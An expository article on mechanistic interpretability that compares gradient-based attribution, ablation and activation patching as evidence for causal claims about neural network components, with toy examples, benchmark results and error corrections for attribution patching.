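# Gradients and ablation as evidence for causal claims about neural network components

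## What gradients and ablations measure

A neural network turns an input into an output through millions or billions of small arithmetic steps, with no labels explaining what each step does. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work this out. It studies components, meaning any parts of the network that a researcher can single out: a neuron, an attention head (in a language model, a unit that moves information from one word's position to another), a layer's whole output, or a connection between two of these.

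Researchers have two main ways to find out what a component contributes. Ablation means removing the component, or replacing its output, and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. A gradient is the rate at which the behaviour would change if the component's output moved by a tiny amount. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) adds a third family, which fits a simple linear model as a stand-in for the network. Ablation and gradients each give one number per component, but the two numbers measure different things, so neither is simply a measure of "how much this component matters". On a nonlinear network, they can differ in size and even in sign.

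### Four choices behind a causal question

Most causal work on neural networks uses a counterfactual idea of cause, which *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces to David Hume and the twentieth-century philosopher David Lewis. An event E depends on an event C if E would have happened had C happened, and would not have happened had C not happened. To test for this dependence, researchers can rerun a network as often as they like and change any internal value, but they must first decide what "had C not happened" means. An attention head, for example, always outputs some list of numbers, so researchers can only replace its output, not remove it. Even zeros are values that later layers will compute with. The question "does this component cause this behaviour?" therefore has no answer until the researcher specifies the component, the replacement value, the test inputs, and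 the metric, which is the single number that scores the behaviour.

Changing only the inputs can change which components a test identifies. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If the replacement values come from a run on "The Louvre is in", the test identifies components that process the landmark. If they come from a run on an Italian version of the sentence, it identifies components that track the language and may miss the components that recall facts, because the model uses those for both sentences.

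The choice of metric matters just as much. Mueller revisited an analysis of how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. The original analysis scored components by their effect on the model's choice of next word. It found a feature (an interpretable pattern of activation) in layer 3 that represented "next item in the sequence", but found nothing feeding into it. Mueller changed only the metric, from the model's output to that feature's activation, and found a chain of features in earlier layers that detected particular numbers, then runs of numbers in any order, then increasing runs. The metric's scale also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component that adds 2 to an answer's raw score may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting score.

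### Ablation and activation patching

Write $f(x, v)$ for the metric when the network runs on input $x$ while the researcher holds the component's output at $v$ and lets everything after it compute as usual. The component's ordinary output is $a(x)$, so $f(x, a(x))$ is the score of the untouched network. Then

$$\text{ablation effect} = f(x, a(x)) - f(x, v),$$

usually as an average over many inputs. A positive number means that the metric fell when the component's own contribution went away. The variants differ only in $v$, and Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set them out in much this form:

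- Zero ablation uses $v = 0$.
- Mean ablation uses $v = \mathbb{E}[a(X')]$, the component's average output over a dataset.
- Resample ablation uses $v = a(X')$, its output on some other input drawn at random.
- Activation patching uses $v = a(x')$, its output on a contrasting input $x'$ that the researcher has picked to differ from $x$ in one chosen respect.

These replacements measure different quantities, rather than estimating the same one more or less accurately. *FlyHack* (2026), a test of causal claims about a model of the fly's visual system, treats zero, mean and counterfactual replacement as separate causal questions. Li and Janson caution that any of them can hurt the network in two ways. A replacement can delete information that later components needed, or it can "spoof" by inserting false information, so that the network handles the input as if it were a different one or enters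 a state that never occurred in training. Only the deletion reflects what the component was contributing, and in their measurements spoofing often causes more of the harm. Mueller considers zero ablation unprincipled unless zero is the component's resting value, and *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) relays the argument that mean replacement also moves the network away from activations it could really have.

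Activation patching can test either necessity or sufficiency, depending on its direction. It uses a clean input, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted input, on which it does not. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run ("noising") tests necessity, meaning whether the behaviour breaks without the component's proper output. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run ("denoising") tests sufficiency, meaning whether that one activation restores the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If a later component fires only when A and B both do, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one does not restore it. If A or B alone is enough, noising only one has no effect, but denoising either one fully restores the behaviour. The two directions are easy to swap, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*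 (2024), a review of the field, explains them as above in its text but reverses them in a figure caption.

"Sufficient" is also a weaker claim here than it sounds, because a sufficient component may still depend on earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps: an early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the pair into "Prize". With random words as the corrupted input, denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean activation already reflects the head's output. Noising finds the neuron, the head and both words. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, still rates sufficiency as much stronger evidence than damage on removal, which seems right as long as one remembers that a denoised activation carries the effects of everything upstream.

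An ordinary ablation lets every later component respond, so it measures the component's total effect on the output. The direct effect is the part that reaches the output without passing through later components. Researchers isolate it with path patching, which lets the change travel along only one path. The two effects can differ completely. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder's direct effect on survival is negative, its effect through the ducking is positive, and its total effect is zero, because the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but survival does not depend on the boulder. Mueller expects this kind of non-transitive dependence to be the norm in neural networks.

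The terminology in this area is inconsistent. Mueller treats the component as an intermediate step between input and output and calls what activation patching measures an "indirect effect", while *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) calls it the component's "direct causal effect". Both terms mean the total effect of changing the component.

### Gradients at a point and along a path

The gradient is the slope of the metric at the component's actual output:

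$$g(x) = \left.\frac{\partial f(x, v)}{\partial v}\right|_{v = a(x)}$$

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing it, adds up every route from the component to the output, so $g$ is the total effect of a very small change. A slope alone takes no account of how large the component's output is. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two investments whose combined worth after ten years is $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. Someone has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, tell the investor where the next dollar should go. The contributions to the final sum are 105,000 and 10,000 dollars, in the opposite order. To get a contribution, one multiplies the slope by the value:

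$$\text{gradient times activation} = a(x) \cdot g(x)$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes gradient times activation as a first-order estimate of the change in output when the activation goes to zero. The estimate follows the tangent line from the actual activation back to zero and measures the drop. Gradient times activation therefore predicts the effect of zero ablation. Perhaps for this reason, *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018), which checks several scores for hidden units against ablation, warns that the check artificially favours gradient times activation.

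Attribution patching makes the same kind of forecast for activation patching:

$$(a(x') - a(x)) \cdot g(x) \;\approx\; f(x, a(x')) - f(x, a(x))$$

When an activation is replaced with zero, the estimated change is minus the gradient times the activation, and the estimated drop has the opposite sign. Edge attribution patching applies the same idea to a connection by multiplying the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input.

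People accept the approximation because it takes little compute. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 1,200 attention heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-word prompt takes 120,000 runs of the model. Attribution patching covers them all with two forward passes and one backward pass, which together take about as much compute as four runs. Nanda puts the speed-up at 30,000 times and recommends using the method to generate hypotheses, then checking them with real patching, because the linear approximation gets less accurate as the patched activation gets larger.

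Another remedy is to stop relying on the slope at one point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline to the actual value. Let $F(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ be the metric as a function of $n$ components in one layer, on a fixed input, with actual values $a$ and baseline values $a'$. The score of component $i$ is

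$$\text{IG}_i = (a_i - a_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(a' + \alpha(a - a'))}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In practice 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral. The scores satisfy a property called completeness, that is, they add up to the difference between the two ends of the path:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{IG}_i = F(a) - F(a')$$

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness makes the size and sign of a score meaningful. A score of 0.3 accounts for 0.3 units of the difference in output between the endpoints. Scores from gradient times activation or from single ablations do not always add up to that difference.

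Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients for inputs, such as the pixels of an image. In the post *Interpretability*, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argues for using the method on internal activations as well, but admits that its team has no principled way to pick the baseline. The obvious choices, zero and the dataset average, can both make the attributions add up to different totals at different layers. One commenter on the post doubted that any sensible method could satisfy completeness, and someone replied that scores without some such bound could hardly be called attributions.

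Ablation of a single component turns out to fit the same picture. Ancona and colleagues observe that the effect of setting $a_i$ to zero equals $a_i$ times the average slope along a path on which only that component moves:

$$F(a) - F(a_1, \dots, 0, \dots, a_n) = a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(a_1, \dots, \alpha a_i, \dots, a_n)\, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of zero, all the scores multiply an activation by a slope, but they differ in where they take the slope. Gradient times activation takes it at the actual activations. Single ablation averages it as only one component moves from zero to its actual value, and integrated gradients averages it as all the components move together. In a linear network the slope is the same everywhere, so the scores coincide. Ancona and colleagues also prove that unless the network behaves linearly, none of these scores can add up correctly to the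 effect of removing every possible group of features. All the methods gave equivalent results on one of their test networks, a very shallow classifier of film reviews that was close to linear.

### Four one-line networks

Networks small enough to work through by hand show how gradients and ablations behave in the nonlinear case. In each, every component has activation 1, the replacement value is zero, and $y$ is the metric.

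| Network | Gradient times activation | Ablating one component | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y = 2a$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $y = \min(1, 3a)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $y = a(1 - a)$ | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| $y = \min(1, a + b)$ | 0 for each | 0 for each (1 for both at once) | 0.5 for each |

For $y = 2a$ the slope is 2 everywhere, and zeroing $a$ takes $y$ from 2 to 0. There is nothing to disagree about.

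The function $y = \min(1, 3a)$ rises with slope 3 until $a$ reaches one third, then stays flat. At $a = 1$ the function is saturated. Its slope is 0, so the gradient score is 0, although setting $a$ to zero lowers $y$ from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients averages a slope of 3 over the first third of the path and 0 over the rest, which gives 1. Sundararajan and colleagues use a function of the same shape to argue against plain gradients. Real networks often flatten more gently, but the gradient score can still be far too low. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of a curve that rises by 0.993 between 0 and 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at the end, so gradient times input is about thirty times too small. The common ReLU unit, which outputs zero for any negative input, causes a related problem. While it is off, it passes no gradient back, so a component whose only route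 to the output runs through it scores 0, even if patching that component would switch the unit on.

For $y = a(1 - a)$ at $a = 1$, by contrast, the gradient detects a dependence that zero ablation misses. The slope there is $1 - 2a = -1$, so a small increase in $a$ would lower $y$ and a small decrease would raise it. But $y$ is 0 at both $a = 1$ and $a = 0$, so zero ablation gives $a$ an effect of 0. Integrated gradients also gives 0, because completeness requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the endpoints, and $a$ is the only component. A researcher who relied on zero ablation would therefore discard a component that affects $y$. Replacing $a$ with 0.5, where $y$ peaks at 0.25, would give an effect of $0 - 0.25 = -0.25$, which has the same sign as the gradient.

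The gradient is not a reliable guide to the size of an effect. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a unit that outputs zero until its input exceeds 10 and then outputs the excess. At an input of 10.1, the output is 0.1 and the gradient is 1. Gradient times input is therefore 10.1, but setting the input to zero lowers the output by only 0.1.

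The last network, $y = \min(1, a + b)$, also comes from Shrikumar and colleagues. With both components at 1, the sum is 2, and $y$ is flat for any sum above 1, so each component's gradient score is 0. Ablating either component alone lowers the sum to 1, which leaves $y$ at 1, so the ablation effect is also 0. Ablating both lowers $y$ from 1 to 0. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and Mueller argues that counterfactual methods will systematically miss causes of this kind. In the second and third networks, one test caught what the other missed. Here both tests miss the contributions of $a$ and $b$ because the function is flat above 1, so a zero on both tests is no evidence that the components are idle.

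Joint ablation can reveal redundancy once researchers know which components to ablate together. The language model GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and therefore 10,296 pairs, so testing every pair is feasible. But redundancy can involve more than two components, and *Matryoshka attribution* notes that a complete causal account of $n$ components requires an intervention on every subset, or $2^n$ runs.

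Integrated gradients does flag both components. Along the joint path, $a$ and $b$ rise from 0 together and their sum reaches 1 at the halfway mark. The output's slope with respect to each is 1 before that point and 0 after it, so each gets 0.5, and the two scores add up to the full change of 1. No experiment on $a$ alone produces that 0.5, however. It is a share of the joint effect that depends on the path. If $a$ moves first and $b$ second, $a$ gets 1 and $b$ gets 0. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight path by proving that it is the only one that always treats interchangeable components equally, but they acknowledge that there are alternatives that average over many paths. For $\min(a, b)$ with $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $a$, while averaging over the two orders in which they can move splits it evenly. They call the preference for either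 answer "somewhat subjective".

The difference between removing parts singly and removing them together also appears in trained networks. Ancona and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits by deleting pixels from a picture of a zero, starting with the highest-ranked. At first, the score for "zero" fell faster when pixels were ranked by ablating each one alone. After about 20 deletions, the ranking from integrated gradients lowered the score more. They explain that many pixels in the blank centre of the digit do the same job, so removing one has little effect unless others are removed too.

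## Searching language models with gradients and checking by patching

Researchers most often combine the two methods by using gradients to choose which components to patch, because large models have too many to patch them all. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, give the example of Chinchilla 70B, a language model from DeepMind. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), it has 2.7 billion neuron activations, since each neuron has a separate activation at every token, and patching each one takes a separate run of the model. They propose first estimating the effect of every component with attribution patching. The researcher then sorts the components by the size of the estimate, ignoring its sign, and patches them one at a time from the top of the list.

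The costs are easiest to count in forward passes, which are single runs of the model, and backward passes, which compute gradients and cost about twice as much. For one pair of prompts, in a model with $N$ components and $L$ layers, the costs are:

| Step | Passes |
|---|---|
| Patching every component | $N$ forward |
| Attribution patching for every component | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Recomputing attention weights (first fix, below) | fewer than 2 extra forward |
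| Dropping each layer in turn (second fix, below) | $L$ extra backward, or about half that with reuse |
| Patching a shortlist of $k$ components | $k$ forward |

If the gradient overrates a component, patching it takes one forward pass and exposes the mistake, but a component the gradient underrates sits far down the list, where nobody patches it. Kramár and colleagues therefore judge a screening method by the total compute a researcher uses before having patched the $K$ components with the largest true effects.

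### Good circuits from poor estimates

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) gave early evidence for gradient screening in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, which introduced edge attribution patching. They scored every connection in small language models and kept the $k$ highest-scoring ones as the circuit. They treated circuits that earlier researchers had worked out for three tasks as the correct answers. In indirect object identification, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the greater-than task, it completes a span of years with an end year later than the start year. In the docstring task, it fills in the documentation of a piece of code.

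The rival method, ACDC, goes through the network's connections and removes each one whose patching barely changes the metric. Edge attribution patching separated the known circuit from the other connections better than ACDC did on two of the three tasks and worse on the third.

The gradient scores themselves were poor estimates of the patching effects. On the docstring task, the only one where Syed and colleagues compared the two, the scores explained only 27% of the variation in the effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, which they take to mean that the gradient makes connections look about twice as important as they are. They examined the worst cases by moving an activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value. The metric rose at first and then levelled off, so the tangent line at the starting point overestimated the total change.

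A score that is off by a factor of two can still lead to the right decision about whether to keep a connection. On the indirect-object task, only six connections outside the circuit scored beyond ±0.25. Syed and colleagues also compared the scores with circuits that people had found, which they call imperfect, rather than with patching effects. Their result therefore supports using the gradient to find roughly the connections that people find, but gives much less support to reading a score as the size of an effect. Running ACDC on the connections that survived the gradient screen improved recovery further, and they recommend using the two methods in that order.

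The gradient screen fails completely with one metric, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which ACDC's designers had recommended for scoring patches. It measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. The divergence is never negative and is zero when nothing has changed, so the unpatched model is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero and every component gets a score of zero. Patching still works with this metric because it makes a finite change to the model, which can raise the divergence above zero.

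### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues tested the procedure on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and traced the gradient's false negatives to two sources.

The first is saturated attention. At each token, an attention head compares that token's "query" vector with a "key" vector from every token it can attend to. The softmax function turns the resulting match scores into weights that sum to 1. When only one key changes, its weight follows the S-shaped logistic curve $\sigma(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, where $s$ is its match score relative to the others.

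Suppose that $s = 6$ on the clean prompt, which gives a weight of 0.998. Patching the key moves $s$ to −2 and the weight to 0.119, a fall of 0.88, so the head now attends mostly to other tokens. But the slope of the curve at 6 is only 0.0025. Multiplying this slope by the change of −8 gives an estimated fall of 0.02, about 44 times too small.

The fix is to compute the attention weights exactly and to apply the linear approximation only to what comes after them. For a query, this means combining the query from the corrupted run with the keys from the clean run, which gives a new set of weights $w'_k$. The estimate becomes

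$$\sum_k (w'_k - w_k)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_k},$$

where $w_k$ are the clean weights and $f$ is the metric. Keys take more work, because each key affects the weights at many tokens, but a rearrangement of the calculation keeps the whole fix below the cost of two forward passes. In the example, the estimate would now start from the true fall of 0.88. On Pythia-12B, many of the pronounced misses were queries and keys whose patches changed the attention weights a great deal, and this fix produced most of the improvement. It does nothing about saturation further downstream.

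The second source is cancellation between a component's direct effect and its indirect effect through later components. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. If the linear approximation overstates the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

To disrupt the cancellation, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient at one layer at a time, a method they call GradDrop. Each blocked layer $\ell$ gives a new estimate $\hat{I}_\ell$ that leaves out every route through that layer. For a single pair of prompts, the final score is

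$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} |\hat{I}_\ell| .$$

The divisor is $L-1$ because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero. Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the indirect effect passes through just one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The estimates add up to 1.10, and dividing by 11 gives 0.10. This equals the true total by coincidence. The method only has to rank the component high enough for someone to patch it.

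The evidence for this second diagnosis is thinner. Kramár and colleagues compared the direct effect with the total effect for the three neurons that GradDrop recovered most clearly. In two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes. Cancellation also depends heavily on the prompt, so averaging over many prompts reduces the benefit of GradDrop.

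Attribution patching with both fixes, called AtP\*, still missed a small minority of components. Even the plain version found the important components with less compute than any alternative the researchers tried, including patching components in blocks. It did only somewhat worse on pairs of unrelated text snippets than on carefully matched prompts. However, they measured exact effects for only a handful of prompt sets, because exhaustive patching takes so much compute.

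### Bounding what the screen missed

A researcher who cannot patch every component can still put a limit on the effects of any that the list ranked too low. Kramár and colleagues set aside the components at the top of the list (1,024 of them in one demonstration), then patch random subsets of the rest, all members of a subset at once. They estimate each component's effect by subtracting the average change in the runs that don't patch it from the average change in the runs that do, so every run provides evidence about every remaining component. A statistical test then finds the smallest threshold $\theta$ for which the data rule out, at a chosen confidence such as 99%, that any remaining component has an effect larger than $\theta$.

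The bound assumes that the effect of patching a subset is roughly the sum of the effects of patching each member alone, which is false for components that can substitute for each other. In the earlier network $y = \min(1, a + b)$, the output changes only when both components are set to zero. If each component has a 1% chance of being in a subset, only 1% of the runs that patch $a$ will also patch $b$, so the estimated effect of $a$ will be 0.01. The test would correctly show that neither component has a large effect when patched alone.

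### Circuits on a common benchmark

A claim about a circuit concerns many components together, and patching them singly does not test it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark that does. For each method they ranked a model's connections, kept the top 0.1%, then 0.2%, and so on up to all of them, and set every connection outside the circuit to its value on a contrasting input. Faithfulness is the fraction of the full model's behaviour that the circuit retains:

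$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the model's scores for two answers, $C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every connection ablated. One of the benchmark's scores is the area between the curve of faithfulness against circuit size and the horizontal line at 1, so a perfect method scores 0. The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit. For that model, the score measures how reliably a method ranks the circuit's connections above the others, and a perfect score is 1.

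| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect object | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

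Lower is better in the last three columns. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, computed in five steps between the two inputs, did best on average across the benchmark. Plain edge attribution patching was competitive.

The exact patching results in the second row are surprising. Exact patching won narrowly on GPT-2, but it did much worse than its own approximation on Qwen and ranked the known circuit worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, which makes its averages noisier. It also measures each connection separately, and separate effects may not predict what happens when a researcher ablates thousands of connections together. The second problem affects the gradient methods too, so it cannot by itself explain why they did better. Under either explanation, exact patching is not a safe standard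 for judging whether a circuit is correct.

### The second-order error

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse where the estimate goes wrong and how to repair it. Attribution patching is the first term of a Taylor expansion, which describes a function as a straight line plus corrections for its bends. With $f$, $a$ and $g$ as before for the metric, the activation and the gradient, and $\delta$ for the change that patching makes,

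$$f(a + \delta) - f(a) = g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta).$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes as the activation moves. The middle term is the error due to curvature at the starting point. The remainder $\Phi$ is the rest of the error, and it is no larger than $L_3\|\delta\|^3/6$ if the Hessian changes at a rate of at most $L_3$ along the path.

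The whole Hessian $H$ would require far too much computation, but the middle term requires only its product with $\delta$. One backward pass computes the gradient $g$. The dot product of $g$ and $\delta$ is a single number, and a second backward pass differentiates it to give $H\delta$. Zhang and Wang add $\frac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\delta$ to the original estimate and call this the Hessian-vector-product correction.

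The correction works well for a gentle bend and badly for a sharp one. In the earlier attention example, it raises the predicted fall from 0.02 to 0.10, and the true fall is 0.88. The multi-step version handles this by splitting the patch into $K$ equal steps and recomputing the gradient and curvature at the start of each one:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ g(a_{k-1}) \cdot \frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(a_{k-1})\,\delta \right], \qquad a_{k-1} = a + \frac{k-1}{K}\,\delta .$$

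Each step is $K$ times shorter, so the bound on its remainder is $K^3$ times smaller. Summed over $K$ steps, the total bound is $K^2$ times smaller. With five steps, the predicted fall in the attention example is 0.92, within 5% of the true value.

Zhang and Wang measured the results on attention heads. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest patching effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

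| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual completion | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

These errors are for the heads that matter most. Across all heads, the median relative error of plain attribution patching was between 4% and 7% in each of four models.

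On Pythia-410M, one correction step more than doubled the error. Patching moved the activations so far that the curvature at the starting point poorly predicted the rest of the path, and the estimate overshot. With five steps, the error was only about four percentage points lower than with no correction. Correction hardly helped on the factual task or on Gemma-2-9B, where five steps reduced the error from 61% to 57%.

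Curvature may not fully explain the errors in these cases. Averaging a head's slope along its own path should converge on the exact patching effect, as the formula for single ablations shows. Yet on Pythia-410M the error of that average was 17.3% with 10 points on the path and 18.5% with 35. Either the metric bends too sharply for 35 points to capture, or something else, such as numerical precision, makes the two measurements differ.

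Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the network downstream of the component rather than to the component's own nonlinearity. This is true almost by construction for attention heads, because a head's output enters the rest of the network without passing through a nonlinearity of its own. The evidence for neurons is mixed. Correcting the estimate with the curvature of the neuron's activation function gave errors above 750%, but the correction as they write it, half that curvature times $\delta^2$, leaves out the slope of the metric with respect to the neuron's output, so its units don't match the metric's.

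Their other measurements suggest that the local function affects the error considerably. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% for activations just before a neuron's activation function and 4% for activations just after it, and only that function lies between the two. Kramár and colleagues measure neurons after the function because the effect is more linear there.

### A score for unreliable estimates

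The same expansion gives a warning sign. Zhang and Wang define the reliability score as the size of the curvature term relative to the original estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|g \cdot \delta|}$$

A score near 0 means that curvature hardly changes the estimate, and a score near 1 means that it could double or cancel the estimate. Despite the name, a high score means that the estimate may be unreliable. The score in the attention example is 4, which is high enough to flag the component, even though one correction step cannot repair the estimate.

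Zhang and Wang used the score with a threshold of 0.3 to check estimates for 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, looking for relative errors above 50%. The score flagged 40% of the components. It caught 89% of these large errors (its recall), and 36% of the flagged components had one (its precision). These figures imply that about 16% of all the estimates had large errors, compared with about 3% of those the score didn't flag. The score is therefore much better at ruling out large errors than at identifying them, which suits a researcher who mainly wants to avoid missing them. The threshold may not carry over to other experiments, since it flagged only 7% of components in a separate test on the same model.

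In one GPT-2 example, the reliability score helped identify a head whose effect the gradient underestimated. On the indirect-object task, patching ranked head 11 of layer 4 seventh among the model's 144 heads, with an effect of 0.765. The gradient estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so a researcher who patched only the gradient's top 20 would not have tested it. The head's reliability score was 1.32, far above the threshold, and one correction step raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

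Single cases like this matter more than the overall ordering, which the correction barely changes. Kendall's rank correlation with patching, which runs from −1 to 1, was between 0.35 and 0.72 before correction and rose by at most 0.015. The correction helps with heads near the cutoff for the shortlist. On the greater-than task in GPT-2, the share of the true top five heads found in the estimated top five rose from 70% to 83% with five steps.

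Zhang and Wang recommend screening all components and correcting only those with high scores. But the numerator of the score is the one-step correction, so computing the score already gives the correction. The score saves work only when it is used to select components for a method that needs more computation, such as a multi-step correction or an actual patch.

The correction is also cheap only when one calculation covers all components. Zhang and Wang describe doing this by multiplying the Hessian by the changes in every component together and reading off each component's share. With $H_{ij}$ for the block of the Hessian that links components $i$ and $j$, the share of component $i$ is

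$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j .$$

Only the first term comes from patching $i$ alone. The sum describes interactions with components that the patch would leave unchanged. Removing the sum takes a separate calculation with two backward passes for each component, whereas patching the component takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer. Patching all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt, which is feasible, and Zhang and Wang needed those exact effects to measure the errors. The case for approximation is much stronger for neurons and connections, which are far more numerous.

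They also ran the corrected scores on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, this time calculating each connection separately. The multi-step version beat both plain edge attribution patching and the integrated-gradients version on both of the benchmark's measures in five of six settings; the exception was Gemma-2-2B on the indirect-object task. If moving the scores closer to the exact effects improves the circuits, then the small number of examples probably explains more of exact patching's poor results than testing connections one at a time does.

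### Learning the error from a few patches

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) correct gradient estimates without using second derivatives. Each patch in the verification stage measures a component's true effect, which also shows the error in that component's gradient estimate. If other components have similar errors, a few patches can correct the estimates for components that were not patched.

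On a single prompt, the estimates for many components err in the same direction. The Guided-AP method patches a small sample of components from across the range of estimates and takes the median error. It adds that median to the estimate of every component it has not patched, then uses its remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates. Patching the sample leaves fewer patches for checking those components, so the method helps only if the shared error is large enough to make up for the loss.

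With 256 patches per layer on neurons of Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP cut the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same running time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. On the larger Qwen3-32B, with patches on about 1% of the neurons in each layer, it cut the error by 14% to 18%.

The components used to measure the median error have to be a representative sample. Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce the number of patches by measuring it on the components at the top of the list, which they were patching anyway. This raised the error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it in two of the three Gemma settings. The components with the largest estimates have unusual errors, so good agreement between estimates and patching on a shortlist is weak evidence that the estimates below it are accurate.

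How much time Guided-AP saves depends on the task. On the indirect-object task, patching from the top of the list took almost eight times as long as Guided-AP to bring the average error on Gemma down to 1% of the total effect. On subject–verb agreement, patching just 32 neurons per layer reached that target faster than Guided-AP. On factual completion, Guided-AP only got the error down to 1.2%. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects, so Guided-AP helps researchers who need accurate numbers for thousands of components but offers little to those who only want to find the top few.

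Guided-AP estimates a separate error for each component from many prompts of the same kind. In an illustration on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error, and components with inaccurate gradient estimates on one set of prompts tended to have inaccurate estimates on another. For attention heads in two Qwen models, adding each head's average past error to its gradient estimate cut the error in average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%. On the indirect-object task, the same correction raised the error by 52% for one of the models. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they had measured past errors mainly on prompts where the head's estimate was large.

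They also distinguish between using a past error to choose which components to patch, which requires only the error's size, and using it to correct an estimate, which also requires its sign. A component whose error is large and keeps changing sign should be patched every time, because no fixed correction will make its estimate reliable.

### What the patching check establishes

All of these refinements treat patching as the truth and measure the gradient's error against it. When a component on the shortlist passes the check, the causal evidence comes from the patch. The gradient only helped the researcher find the component, and its agreement adds little further support because the score estimates the effect of the same intervention, with the same metric, prompts and replacement value. A badly chosen contrast will therefore mislead both methods in the same way. Mueller and colleagues point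 out that if the contrasting prompt in the indirect-object task replaces a name with a random one, the test concerns how the model prefers the right name to a random name, not how it produces the right name at all. A perfect match between gradient and patching would not reveal this problem. It would also not reveal components that can compensate for each other, as in $y = \min(1, a + b)$, where the gradient and single patches both give each component an effect of zero.

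## Small transformers that sort and reverse: redundant components

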